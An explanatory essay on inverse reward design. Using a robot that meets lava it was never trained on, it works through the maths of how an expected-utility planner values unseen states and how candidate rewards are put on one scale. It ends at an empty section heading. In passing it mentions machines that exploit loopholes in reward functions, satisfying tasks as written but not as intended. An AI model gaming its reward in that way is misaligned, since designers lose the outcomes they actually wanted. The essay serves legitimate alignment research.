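# Why expected-utility planning gives unseen states their prior average value, and whether that justifies caution about catastrophe

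## Background: treating a reward function as evidence of what its designer wants

A reward function assigns a number to each situation a robot or other autonomous system can end up in. The designer writes it to express a goal, and a planning program searches for the behaviour that collects the highest total. This works as long as the numbers match what the designer cares about in the situations that come up. Designers cannot foresee every situation, and a machine that meets one they never considered still needs a number for it in order to plan. One way to get that number is to average over everything the designer might have wanted.

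The standard example comes from *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017). An engineer, Alice, is building a robot, Rob, that has to drive to a target. She expects it to meet lawns and dirt paths, so she trains a classifier to tell them apart and writes a reward function that uses the classifier's output. The reward favours reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass where possible. Rob then meets lava. The classifier was never trained on lava, so it returns a meaningless label, the reward function turns that label into an arbitrary number, and Rob may well drive straight in. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the paper's first author, retold the story in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about research on risks from AI. In that version, the robot ships to all fifty US states, including Hawaii, where there is lava. In a simpler version of the example, Rob can detect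 lava, and the only problem is that Alice never considered what reward it should get.

Careful engineers make mistakes like Alice's too. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects cases of machines that satisfied a task as written but not as intended, reports that most experienced developers have learned to expect exploitable loopholes in most reward functions. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) explains that people's preferences are complex and hard to write down exactly, so the machine optimizes an approximation. Having the robot learn the reward from demonstrations doesn't help much. In an example from *GIFT* (2026), a robotics paper, a person shows a robot how to keep a coffee cup away from a laptop. The robot may learn "avoid laptops" when the person meant "avoid liquids near water-sensitive objects". Even a reward that is right for every object in the demonstrations may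 be unpredictable for a new one.

The proxy reward is the function Alice wrote down. The true reward is the function that would score outcomes as she values them, and Rob's software has no direct access to it. The training environment is the set of situations she had in mind while writing the proxy reward, here a map of grass, dirt and target. An unseen state is one with a feature that does not occur in the training environment, such as a lava cell.

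### States, rewards and expectations

A state is a description of the world at one moment, detailed enough to score it and to predict what comes next. For Rob, it is little more than a position on the map and the terrain there. A feature is a measurable property of a state, such as whether the cell is grass. A trajectory is the sequence of states the robot passes through. Reward is the score of a single state, while utility is the total reward over a trajectory. Hadfield-Menell (2021) describes this as the usual convention in his doctoral dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, though he and others often use the two words interchangeably.

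A plan's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a muddy shortcut has a 70% chance of getting Rob to the target, with a utility of 10, and a 30% chance of leaving it stuck, with a utility of −5. The shortcut's expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) = 5.5. If the paved route is sure to give a utility of 5, a planner that maximizes expected utility takes the shortcut, despite the 30% chance of doing worse.

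Rob's software can be uncertain about what Alice wants, just as it is uncertain about mud in that example. If it has a list of candidate true rewards and a probability for each, it can average a plan's utility over the candidates in the same way. The prior is the set of probabilities before the software takes the proxy reward into account, and the posterior is the set afterwards. To get the posterior by Bayes's rule, the software multiplies each candidate's prior probability by the probability that a designer with that true reward would have written this proxy, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

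The uncertainty in a prior over true rewards is commonly taken to be the machine's. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, prefer to assign it to the designer. On their account, a person could in principle write out her own preferences given enough time, but before she starts she does not know which formula will express them. They call this specification uncertainty. The equations of inverse reward design are the same on either reading, but the second suggests judging a prior by how closely it resembles what a designer would expect to discover about her own preferences.

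### The proxy as an observation

Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors proposed treating the proxy reward as evidence of what the designer wants, rather than as the definition of it. In reward design, Alice writes a proxy based on a true reward and a training environment. Inverse reward design uses the proxy and the training environment to infer a probability distribution over true rewards. It is closely related to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from someone's actions, except that here the action is writing a reward function.

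Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with ordinary conversation. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red will usually conclude that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. Interpreting a reward function similarly involves considering why the designer chose it, and the relevant context is the training environment. Their central assumption is that the better the behaviour a proxy produces there, as judged by the true reward, the more likely the designer is to write it.

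In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell imagined a company that wants to sell a robot for tidying living rooms. The company sets up a warehouse to represent the range of homes the robot might enter, hires roboticists, and has them adjust the reward until the robot behaves well there. After that much iteration, the reward is decent evidence of what the company wants in homes like the warehouse, but poor evidence about anything the warehouse lacked.

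The mathematical model starts from a linear reward:

r = w·φ

Here φ is a list of feature counts for a trajectory (how many cells of grass, how many of dirt, whether it reaches the target), and w is a list of weights, one per feature. The dot means: multiply each count by its weight and add up the products. The true reward has weights w*, which Rob's software has to infer. The observation model, which turns the central assumption into a formula, is

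P(proxy | w*, training environment) ∝ exp(β E[w*·φ])

where ∝ means "is proportional to". It is easiest to read from the inside out. Pick some proxy Alice could have written, and let a robot plan with it on the training map. The model treats the robot as a slightly noisy planner, which takes a trajectory with a probability that rises exponentially with the trajectory's proxy reward, so E averages the feature counts over the routes it might take. Now score those average counts with the true weights. The higher the score, the more likely it is that Alice wrote that proxy, and the likelihood climbs exponentially. Choice rules of this form have the name "Boltzmann-rational", and according to *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) they are widespread in psychology, economics and AI as models of how people choose.

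The number β ≥ 0 measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. At β = 0 she picks a proxy at random, so her choice carries no information. As β grows, she becomes more likely to pick the best proxy available, and in the limit she always does. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that rules of this kind model a failure to optimize the true reward and do not by themselves describe someone who is still learning what that reward is.

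In a small made-up example, the training map has two routes to the target, one through six cells of dirt and a shortcut through four cells of grass. The target is known to be worth 10 and each dirt cell −1, but how much Alice minds grass is uncertain. Each grass cell is worth −3 under candidate A and −1, the same as dirt, under candidate B. Under A, the dirt route is therefore worth 10 − 6 = 4 and the shortcut 10 − 12 = −2. Under B, they are worth 4 and 6. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose Alice could have written only two proxies, one for each route, and that Rob follows either of them exactly. She gives Rob the one for the dirt route.

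With β = 1, Alice writes this proxy with probability e⁴/(e⁴ + e⁻²), or about 0.998, if A is the truth, and with probability e⁴/(e⁴ + e⁶), or about 0.12, if B is. From even prior odds, Bayes's rule gives A a posterior probability of 0.89. The posterior would be 0.78 with β at 0.5 and 0.98 with β at 2, and it would stay at 0.5 with β at 0. Because β multiplies the reward, doubling every weight has the same effect as doubling β, so a value of β can be interpreted only relative to the scale of the rewards.

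For each candidate w, the denominator in those fractions adds up how well all the proxies Alice might have written would have performed, as scored by w. Without it, a candidate that gives every route a high score would look probable for that reason alone. In a realistic problem the denominator is also the hardest part to compute, since every alternative proxy requires solving a planning problem and there may be infinitely many proxies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer two approximations. One samples a limited number of proxies, and the other replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over trajectories, which turns the calculation into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The calculation then proceeds as if Alice had driven the training map herself β times, with the average feature counts that her proxy produces, so a larger β means more demonstrations.

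Either way, Alice's proxy reward affects the posterior only through the feature counts of the behaviour it produces in the training environment, so the method does not take the numbers in her code literally.

The model has limits that its inventors point out. If Rob's features were the red, green and blue values of each cell instead of terrain types, probably no list of weights would represent the true reward well, and inference cannot find a reward that is not among the candidates. The linear form is not essential, however. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, assumes only that there is a prior over true rewards and that a computer can approximate the posterior. The model of Alice's mistakes is also simple and does not allow for systematic bias, such as forgetting the same kind of hazard every time.

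### From a posterior to a plan

So far Rob has a posterior over the true reward but has not chosen a route. Inferring the reward and choosing a plan are separate steps that are easy to confuse. A wide posterior does not by itself make a planner cautious, since the planner can be very uncertain about lava and still drive through it. The caution in the 2017 experiments came from a separate planning rule, which looks for the plan that does best under the least favourable of a sample of candidate rewards. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) instead attributes the caution to the distribution, which it describes as making the agent aware of its uncertainty about unfamiliar states so that it behaves in a risk-averse manner.

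The appendix to the 2017 paper treats the two steps separately. The most straightforward option it gives for the second step is planning in expectation, which means choosing the plan with the highest reward averaged over the posterior. The paper rejects this option for its purposes because planning in expectation over a set of reward functions is equivalent to planning with their mean. With linear rewards, this follows because the average of w·φ over the posterior is the average w multiplied by φ. In the grass example, the posterior mean cost of a grass cell is 0.89 × 3 + 0.11 × 1, or about 2.8. A planner that averages will choose the same routes as one that is certain grass costs 2.8 a cell, so the spread around that figure doesn't affect its choice.

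Using the posterior mean seems reasonable for grass, because the training map included grass and Alice's proxy favored routes around it. The map had no lava, so designers who agree about everything else have the same reasons to write the same proxy, whether they dread lava or would welcome it, and the posterior does not distinguish between them. The posterior still has a mean for lava, and a planner that maximizes expected reward will assign that mean to every lava cell it considers crossing.

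Hadfield-Menell said in the AXRP interview that such a planner might still go right through the lava, and he did not regard this as plainly a mistake. As far as the robot's software can determine, the new terrain is as likely to destroy Rob as to carry it straight to the target like a magic carpet. Whether Rob crosses or goes round then depends on the average value the planner assigns to lava when nothing Alice wrote has any bearing on lava.

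## Why an unseen state receives the prior average

Under fairly ordinary conditions, a planner that maximizes expected reward scores a lava cell at the mean of the prior, exactly as it would have before Alice wrote anything. The derivation has one step about planning and one about inference, and a map with two routes is enough to illustrate both.

Rob can reach the target by a short route, which crosses four cells of dirt and one of lava, or by a long route of seven dirt cells. Both end at the target, so the reward for arriving does not affect the comparison. Training has established that each dirt cell is worth −1. For lava, the software has only a probability distribution, whose mean also happens to be −1.

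### The spread drops out

Let w_lava be the unknown value of a lava cell. The short route is worth −4 + w_lava, and the long route is worth −7. The prior average of w_lava is −1, so the short route has an expected value of −4 − 1 = −5. This is higher than −7, so Rob crosses the lava.

The same rule reduced the uncertain cost of grass to a single figure of 2.8 a cell:

E[w·φ] = E[w]·φ

The counts in φ are fixed once the planner picks a route, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, even when the weights are correlated. If a plan's outcome is uncertain, as with the muddy shortcut, expected counts replace φ, provided the chance of getting stuck doesn't depend on what Alice wants.

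The short route's expected value stays at −5 however uncertain the software is about lava, as long as lava's average value is −1. If lava is certain to be worth −1, the short route is worth −5. If lava is equally likely to be worth 4 or −6, the short route is worth 0 or −10. If lava is equally likely to be worth 99 or −101, the short route is worth 95 or −105. Rob crosses in all three cases, although in the last he has an even chance of ending up 98 points worse off than on the long route.

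Rob would take the long route only if the mean value of lava were below −3, because that route has three more dirt cells than the short one. Making this planner more careful with unfamiliar terrain therefore requires a more pessimistic prior, since a vaguer one has no effect.

Some researchers accept this property for simplicity. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) infer a posterior over true rewards and then plan with its mean, while acknowledging that this "disregards reward uncertainty".

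### The weight on lava keeps its prior

The other step shows why Alice's proxy leaves the mean for lava where it was. In symbols, the posterior described earlier is

P(w | proxy, training environment) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here φ̃ stands for the average feature counts of Alice's proxy on the training map, and Z(w) is the denominator that runs over all the proxies she might have written.

The training map has no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero, and w_lava contributes nothing to w·φ̃. For the same reason, the lava entry is zero for every other proxy Alice could have written, so Z(w) doesn't depend on w_lava either. The whole fraction therefore depends only on the weights on grass, dirt and target, and we can write it as L(w_seen).

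Suppose also that the prior treats lava as independent of the other terrains, so that P(w) = P(w_seen) × P(w_lava). Then

P(w | proxy, training environment) ∝ [P(w_seen) × L(w_seen)] × P(w_lava)

The term in brackets is the updated distribution for the terrains on the map, and the factor outside is the unchanged prior for lava. The mean for lava is therefore still the prior mean, and by the previous step the planner uses only the mean.

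The argument holds only if neither the numerator nor the denominator contains w_lava. In the earlier grass example, Rob's route under Alice's proxy also had a grass count of zero, yet the probability that grass has a penalty of 3 per cell rose from 0.5 to 0.89. This happened because the grass shortcut was on the map, so it appeared in the denominator as an option Alice had passed up. Avoiding a terrain is evidence about it only if the robot could have driven on it. Both of the usual approximations to Z(w) use routes on the training map, so neither changes this.

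This is normal for Bayesian inference. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Ramachandran and Amir, combines prior knowledge with evidence from an expert's actions. Where that evidence favours no value over any other, the estimate depends only on the prior knowledge.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* lists the problem among its limitations. In its method, the designer answers a series of questions, each a choice between several proxy rewards, and the answers convey more than a single proxy could. But all the questions concern one training environment, so the method cannot infer a weight for a feature missing from that environment. In the paper's experiments, the weights have a uniform prior from −9 to 9 and the program plans with the posterior mean, so a missing feature would get a weight of about 0.

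With several training maps, the likelihood is a product with one factor for each map, so w_lava keeps its prior only if lava is missing from all of them. In Ratner and colleagues' method, the designer writes a separate proxy for each map. For their first user study, they chose five grid worlds so that no single one contained every feature. A terrain missing from one map can then appear on another.

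Whether uncertainty about the reward function matters depends on where the robot will work. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of a robot that learns to bake a cake in a particular kitchen and will stay there. If two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in that kitchen, nobody needs to know which is right. In a new environment, the two functions may recommend different things, and the planner has to rely on the prior to weigh them.

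### Lava needs a feature of its own

The derivation assumes that the reward is linear and that a lava cell has a feature which no training cell has. It can also cover quadratic rewards, in which pairs of features interact. *Active Inverse Reward Design* infers such rewards by treating each product of two features as a further feature with its own weight. A product that includes the lava feature never occurs in training, so its weight keeps its prior mean under the same independence condition. According to the paper, a mean reward of this kind exists only because all the candidate rewards share the same features. Without shared features, each route would still have an average score across the candidate rewards, but no single list of weights would produce it.

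The result can fail when lava is described by features that also occur in training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned about a colour-sensing robot, and a simplified version of it shows how this happens. Suppose Rob's camera records how red and how green each cell is. Grass is all green, dirt is half red and half green, and lava is all red. If training shows that grass is worth −3 and dirt −1, the weight on green must be −3 and the weight on red must be 1, since half of each adds up to −1. The software therefore extrapolates linearly and gives lava +1, a higher value than any terrain Rob has driven on. Training has fixed both weights, so the prior average has no effect and the posterior for lava has no spread.

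A state can also be new because it combines familiar features in an unfamiliar way. One of the 2017 experiments gave the robot two sensors that each labelled cells as grass, dirt or target. The sensors always agreed on the training map, but on the test map the first labelled lava as grass and the second labelled it as the target.

Suppose the target is worth 10 and grass −3. While the sensors agree, only the sum of their two weights for each label affects a route's reward, so the proxy gives evidence about the sum but not about how to divide it. If the prior treats the sensors alike, the posterior mean divides it equally, giving each sensor's target label 5 and its grass label −1.5. The lava cell then scores −1.5 + 5 = 3.5, halfway between grass and target, so a robot planning in expectation would prefer it to grass.

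### Priors that link seen and unseen terrain

Independence between lava and the other terrains is a strong assumption. Someone who minds tyre marks on the lawn may well be protective of the robot too, and then her attitude to grass is evidence about her attitude to lava. The general rule, which needs no independence, is that the posterior mean for lava equals

E[w_lava | proxy] = the average of E[w_lava | w_seen] over the posterior for w_seen

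The software computes lava's expected value under each possible set of values for the familiar terrains, then averages the results, weighting each by the updated probability of that set.

In the earlier grass example, grass was worth −3 under candidate A and −1 under candidate B. Suppose that, under the prior, lava's expected value is −5 if A is true and 0 if B is true. At even odds the mean for lava is −2.5, so the short route scores −6.5 against −7 for the long route, and Rob crosses the lava. After Alice's proxy has raised the probability of A to 0.89, the mean falls to 0.89 × (−5), or about −4.5. The short route now scores about −8.5, so Rob goes round. He changes his route because of how Alice treated grass, even though she has still told him nothing directly about lava.

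For a prior that is jointly Gaussian over grass and lava, the shift has a simple formula:

E[w_lava | proxy] = μ_lava + ρ (σ_lava / σ_grass) (E[w_grass | proxy] − μ_grass)

The μ's are prior means, the σ's are prior standard deviations and ρ is the correlation. Suppose both prior means are −1, the standard deviations are equal, and training moves the mean for grass down to −3. With a correlation of 0.5, the mean for lava falls to −2. With a correlation of −0.5, it rises to 0. If the correlation is 0.5 but the prior standard deviation for lava is three times that for grass, the mean for lava falls to −4, which is low enough that Rob takes the long route. The spread of the prior can therefore affect the decision, but only by changing how far the mean moves.

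The correlation can also raise the estimate for lava. If training had moved the mean for grass up to 1, the first of those priors would have raised the mean for lava from −1 to 0. A robot trained in a gentle garden would then arrive in Hawaii with a higher estimate for lava than it started with, so a correlated prior is an improvement only if the correlation is real.

A prior can also link the values of different terrains without anyone intending it. In *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated ground vehicle from a person's driving instead of from a proxy reward, with a likelihood of the same exponential form. The person stayed almost entirely on asphalt, in a part of a simulated village that had some grass but no mud. Each of the three terrains could be worth −2, −1, 0 or 1, giving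 64 combinations. The prior gave zero probability to the four combinations in which all three terrains have the same value, because any driving looks equally good under them, and equal probability to the other 60.

The prior mean for mud was therefore −0.5. Its posterior mean was −0.687, even though the vehicle had never seen mud. Ellis and colleagues attribute mud's low ranking to high uncertainty about it. Their method does give a terrain the lowest possible value when its uncertainty, on a scale from 0 to 1, reaches 0.99. But mud scored 0.981, so this rule did not apply and −0.687 is a plain average.

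The excluded combinations account for the shift. The driving left almost no doubt that asphalt was worth 1. If grass is also worth 1, mud cannot be, so its possible values are −2, −1 and 0, with a mean of −1. If grass is worth anything else, mud can have any of the four values, with a mean of −0.5. A probability of about 0.37 that grass is worth 1 gives mud a mean of −0.687 and reproduces the uncertainty scores the paper reports for both terrains. The effect is small, and mud would have ranked below grass without it, but a technical exclusion that had nothing to do with mud still changed the value the software assigned to it.

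### What the average is an average of

A mean of −1 or 0 for lava matters to Rob mainly in comparison with the values of the terrains he knows, and training does not always determine those values completely.

Suppose every route on the training map is ten cells long. If each terrain were worth 1 more per cell, every route would gain 10, whatever its mixture of grass and dirt. This would multiply the numerator and each term of the denominator in the likelihood by e^(10β), which cancels. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a closely related result, that adding the same feature counts to every trajectory leaves the posterior unchanged. From routes of equal length, then, the software can learn that grass is worth 2 less than dirt, but not whether dirt and grass are worth 1 and −1 or −9 and −11.

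Suppose the values of grass, dirt and lava have independent Gaussian priors with the same mean and variance. The average of the grass and dirt values is then independent of the difference between them, so learning the difference leaves the expected average at the prior mean. It also leaves lava's expected value there, because lava's value is independent of the other two. If dirt is worth 2 more than grass and the prior mean is 0, the expected values are 1 for dirt, −1 for grass and 0 for lava. If the prior mean is −5, they are −4, −6 and −5.

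Either way, lava's estimated value is midway between those of grass and dirt, with dirt the highest. With more than two familiar terrains, lava's value is the mean of their estimated values. This result does not depend on β, but it does depend on the prior being Gaussian, and a skewed prior can move lava off the midpoint. Between routes of equal length, Rob would choose to cross a cell of lava rather than one of grass, and a cell of dirt rather than either. In effect, the planner treats a terrain Alice never considered as typical of the ones she did.

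These values cause a problem when Rob uses them on a map where the routes differ in length. With dirt at 1 and lava at 0, the long route scores 7 and the short one 4. Rob avoids the lava, but only because he treats each cell of dirt as a small reward, so he would prefer a detour of twenty dirt cells even more.

Training routes of different lengths solve that problem. Suppose a map has two all-dirt routes, one six cells long and the other eight, and Alice's proxy takes the shorter one. With β at 1 and only these two options, she would write such a proxy with probability 0.88 if each cell of dirt is worth −1, 0.5 if it is worth 0, and 0.12 if it is worth 1. A few observations like this are strong evidence that dirt has negative value. They don't change the distribution over lava's value if the prior treats it as independent of dirt's.

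A prior mean of 0 for every terrain isn't neutral, because it favors lava over dirt once the estimate for dirt has settled at −1. The short route now scores −4 against −7 for the all-dirt route, a wider margin than before. Rob would even drive further to cross lava instead of dirt. A route with four cells of dirt and five of lava is two cells longer than the all-dirt route, but it still scores −4. A prior mean of −1 avoids this, but it isn't neutral either, because it assumes that lava is on average as good as dirt.

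### What other readings of the proxy would do

A robot that takes the proxy literally gives lava whatever number Alice's code produces. In some of the 2017 experiments, the proxy assigned 1 to the target, 0.1 to dirt and −0.2 to grass, using labels from a classifier that had not been trained on lava. A lava cell misclassified as the target therefore got ten times the value of a dirt cell. In the simpler experiments, where the robot could detect lava, the experimenters picked the proxy's weights at random, so the number for lava was arbitrary there too.

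On the two-route map, with dirt at −1, a literal robot crosses the lava if the proxy happens to give lava 0 and goes round if it happens to give −5. Both proxies produce the same driving on the training map, so Alice could not tell them apart by testing there. A planner that averages over the posterior treats both proxies alike and, with a prior mean of −1, crosses in either case. Rob's behaviour then no longer depends on the arbitrary value the proxy gives lava, but this does not always make him safer, because a literal robot with the −5 proxy would have kept out of the lava.

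Methods that look for the single best-fitting reward have a similar weakness. Ellis and colleagues compared their Bayesian method with maximum-likelihood learning, which adjusts the weights step by step until the demonstrations become as probable as possible. The demonstrations contained no mud, so mud's weight stayed at its starting value of 0. Grass ended up with a lower weight, −0.304, and in one of three test scenarios the vehicle spent about 90% of its route in mud. The Bayesian version with the nearly uniform prior stayed out of the mud completely in that scenario and in one other. *Active Inverse Reward Design* mentions planning with the most probable reward function when no mean is available. If lava is independent of the other terrains, it then gets the value at the peak of its prior, which can be far from the mean if the prior is lopsided.

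Another drawback of averaging over the posterior is that it can discard a designer's deliberate warnings along with the accidental values the method was built to ignore. Suppose Alice did think of lava and entered −50 for it as a precaution, but drew none on the training map. Under inverse reward design, the −50 has no effect, because a proxy with 0 or 50 in its place would have produced the same behaviour in training.

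A different model of the designer's mistakes would keep some of that warning. Krasheninnikov and colleagues study how to combine two conflicting reward functions, and they consider the possibility that each weight has its own chance of being corrupted. The number written for a feature is then some evidence about its true weight, even if the feature never affected behaviour in training. With Alice's single proxy, if her −50 for lava has a 70% chance of being right and the prior mean of −1 applies otherwise, lava would average 0.7 × (−50) + 0.3 × (−1) = −35.3, and Rob would take the long route.

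## The argument for acting on the average

The derivation explains which number a planner that maximizes expected reward will use for lava. It does not establish that the planner ought to use it. The case for doing so rests on four premises:

1. The candidate rewards are utilities on a common scale, so that one point is worth the same under each of them.
2. A rational agent ranks gambles by their expected utility.
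3. The prior expresses everything known about unseen states, including the possibility that some are disastrous.
4. The machine can learn nothing more before it has to act.

These premises imply that the prior average is the right value to use. A route across lava is a gamble, because its worth depends on which candidate is true. If the candidates are utilities on a common scale, averaging over them gives the route's expected utility, and a rational agent takes the route with the highest expected utility. If the prior leaves nothing out and no more evidence is coming, the agent has no better probabilities to use and no reason to wait.

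Anyone who thinks Rob should keep off the lava despite its mean of −1 must therefore reject one of the premises. The following sections test the premises about the prior and about learning. The other two premises concern averaging itself.

### Why rank gambles by expected utility

The usual support for expected utility is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) restate it in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, which examines which goals a reward function can express. The theorem concerns an agent's preferences between gambles, which are lists of outcomes with known probabilities, and it uses four axioms. Completeness requires the agent to prefer one of any two gambles or be indifferent between them. Transitivity forbids preferences that run in a circle. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better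 than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. The fourth axiom is independence. Preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when some utility function's expected value ranks every gamble as the agent does.

Independence is the most disputed axiom. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, someone who prefers an apple to a banana has to choose between two coins with the same chance of heads. Both coins give her chocolate on tails. On heads, one gives her an apple and the other a banana. Independence requires her to choose the apple coin, whatever the chance of heads. Her choice matters only if the coin lands heads, and then she gets the fruit she prefers. An agent that looks only at the worst possible outcome breaks the axiom, because if it likes chocolate less than either fruit, it is indifferent between the coins.

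This theorem takes its probabilities as given, like the bias of a coin, but there is no given probability for what Alice thinks of lava. Her case needs subjective expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* traces to Leonard Savage's work of 1954. Savage started from preferences between actions whose results depend on unknown facts. If the preferences satisfy his axioms, the agent acts as if it assigned a probability to each possible state of the world and a utility to each result, and chose the action with the highest expected utility. Under one of his axioms, which is closely related to independence, if two actions would have the same result in some states, that result should not affect the choice between them.

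Commenters on *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, an online post, disagree about how much the older theorem proves without Savage's addition. The standard complaint against an agent that violates independence is that it will pay to throw a switch and then pay again to throw it back. One commenter objects that this is a sure loss only if the stated probabilities are correct. Another replies that a single well-understood source of chance, such as a fair coin, is enough to measure the agent's probabilities for other events. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, and is indifferent between a lottery that gives A with 60% probability and B otherwise, and a bet that gives A if some event happens and B if it doesn't. Then the agent is treating the event as 60% likely.

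The reply seems right, but it shows only how to infer the probabilities an agent already has. A machine that is 99% sure lava is a magic carpet can satisfy all of Savage's axioms. The theorems require only consistency, so the argument needs a separate premise that the prior is a good one.

Completeness is also open to doubt, since Alice may have no view about how lava compares with grass. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many hold that rationality does not require a judgement on every pair of options. Most decision theorists ask only that the gaps can be filled without breaking the other rules, which leaves open how to fill them. Rob still has to take some route, and using the prior mean is one way to fill the gap.

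### Why a penalty for variance counts risk twice

If the rewards in the lava example are utilities, it is a mistake to subtract a penalty for uncertainty from their average, because the utilities already reflect the agent's attitude to risk.

Suppose Rob can arrive on time, arrive late or be wrecked. We can choose two points on the utility scale freely, so let a wreck be worth 0 and arriving on time 100. We then value arriving late by finding the gamble that Alice considers exactly as good. If she is indifferent between a certain late arrival and a gamble with a 90% chance of arriving on time and a 10% chance of a wreck, arriving late is worth 90. The value is that high because she dislikes wrecks. If she minded them less, she would accept a riskier gamble in place of the late arrival, and the value would be lower.

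Now Rob finds a shortcut with a 92% chance of arriving on time and an 8% chance of a wreck. Its expected utility is 92, so by Alice's own standards it beats arriving late. The variance is 100² × 0.92 × 0.08 = 736. A planner that subtracts a hundredth of the variance scores the shortcut at about 84.6 and chooses to arrive late. Alice's utilities already account for the risk, so this planner counts it twice and makes a choice she would reject.

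Economists make the same point about money. In *Why Risk Aversion Isn't*, Friedman compares a salary of $60,000 with a bet that leads to $20,000 or $100,000. People buy the more important things first, so losing $40,000 matters more than gaining $40,000. Someone who turns down the bet for this reason is already maximizing expected utility. *Mean-Variance Utility* reports the related argument that ranking gambles by mean and variance conflicts with expected utility except for certain utility functions.

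The objection has force only when the numbers are utilities. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say they want a planner that penalizes trajectories whose utility has high variance. If the weights in their model were Alice's utilities, this would count her aversion to risk twice, but the weights come from a proxy's behaviour on a training map. A grass weight of −3 measures how far Alice would have Rob drive to avoid a cell of grass. Nobody has asked her whether an even chance of −6 or 0 would be just as good as a certain −3. If it would not, the weights are more like dollars than utilities, and a penalty for variance may be a crude substitute for the attitude to risk that they leave out. It is cleaner to convert the rewards into utilities, including any diminishing returns, and then average.

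### Putting the candidates on one scale

Even if each candidate is a proper utility function, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not provide a way to add two of them together, because it fixes each one only up to an added constant and a positive multiple. Adding a constant to one candidate changes every plan's expected utility by the same amount and so doesn't affect the decision, but multiplying one candidate by a positive number can change which plan is best.

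On the two-route map, each dirt cell is still worth −1, but a lava cell now has two candidate values. The mild candidate is 1, with probability 0.8, and the harsh candidate is −9, with probability 0.2, so the mean is again −1. The short route beats the long one by 4 points under the mild candidate and loses by 6 under the harsh one. On average it is ahead by 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = 2 points, so Rob crosses the lava.

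Multiplying every number in the harsh candidate by 100, including the one for dirt, does not change how that candidate ranks gambles. But the average becomes 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 600 = −116.8, so Rob goes round. Any factor above about 2.7 would also make him go round. An exchange in the comments on *When Goodharting is optimal* explains that a change of scale has the same effect on the decision as a change in probability. Here, multiplying by 100 has the same effect as raising the harsh candidate's probability from 0.2 to 0.96.

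So a planner that averages needs a normalisation, a rule for choosing each candidate's scale. Inverse reward design has an implicit one. Doubling a candidate's weights has the same effect as doubling β, so the candidate's scale partly reflects how reliably Alice designs rewards, which need not match how much she has at stake.

Philosophers have studied the same problem for someone who is unsure which moral theory is true and wants to average over the theories. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* uses the example of average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their average wellbeing, and total utilitarianism, which ranks them by the sum. If the two theories are matched on worlds with one inhabitant, the total view determines almost every real choice about population, even for someone who thinks it improbable, but the average view does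 if they are matched on worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ inhabitants.

Another example is a person who is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and gives the remaining 0.0001% to a view that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If the two views place the same value on a life, maximizing expected value would require her not to lie even to save billions of people. The paper calls such views fanatical and proposes a principle of "equal say", on which equally probable theories should have equal influence over decisions.

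The simplest way to apply it is to give every theory the same distance between its best and worst options. This fails when a theory sorts nearly everything into two classes. In the paper's example, Sophie is 99% sure of a utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% sure that lying is absolutely wrong. Matching the ranges makes a lie as bad as the ten billion lives of agony, so she must not lie to a murderer, even to save her family. The paper tentatively recommends equalizing the variance of each theory's values across options instead.

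When the candidates disagree about a catastrophe, giving them equal say can ignore how severe it would be. Rob has only two routes, so matching the ranges makes the gap between them equal to 1 under both candidates. The short route then wins by 0.8 to 0.2, and it would win by the same margin if the harsh candidate put lava at −9 million. Equalising the variance over the two routes gives the same result. The paper avoids normalising separately for each decision because doing so can lead to circular choices and makes every decision equally important to every theory. It recommends normalising over all the decisions an agent might face, weighted by their prior probability.

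That helps, but a limit remains. Consider a candidate that scores every option 0 except for a fraction q, which it scores −L. The standard deviation is L√(q(1 − q)), so dividing by it turns the loss into

−L / (L√(q(1 − q))) = −1/√(q(1 − q))

and L has cancelled. If 1% of options are disasters, each counts as about −10, whether the original loss was a thousand points or a billion. The rule that stops an improbable theory from taking over also discards information about how bad a disaster is.

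*best utility normalisation method to date* proposes a different benchmark, a lottery that picks a candidate at random, according to the probabilities, and follows its best plan. Each candidate is rescaled so that its best plan beats this lottery by 1. The lottery never includes a plan that is not best under any candidate, and it does not depend on how one counts the options. The method's acknowledged flaw is that it favours likely candidates twice, once in the rescaling and again in the weighting by probability. On Rob's map, the gap between the routes becomes 1/0.2 = 5 under the mild candidate and 1/0.8 = 1.25 under the harsh one. After weighting by probability, the mild candidate outweighs the harsh one by 4 to 0.25, or 16 to 1, although it is only four times as likely.

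No neutral way to choose a common scale has emerged, but Rob's problem is easier than Sophie's. His candidates may agree about dirt, grass and the target and differ only about lava. It is then natural to set the scale using the terrains they agree on, as the running example does by fixing dirt at −1. The calculation still takes into account how bad a disaster could be, so there is still a risk that a very improbable disaster will determine the plan. Where the candidates agree on little, the planner's designer has to assume a common scale and defend that assumption.

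### Committing to the likelier reward

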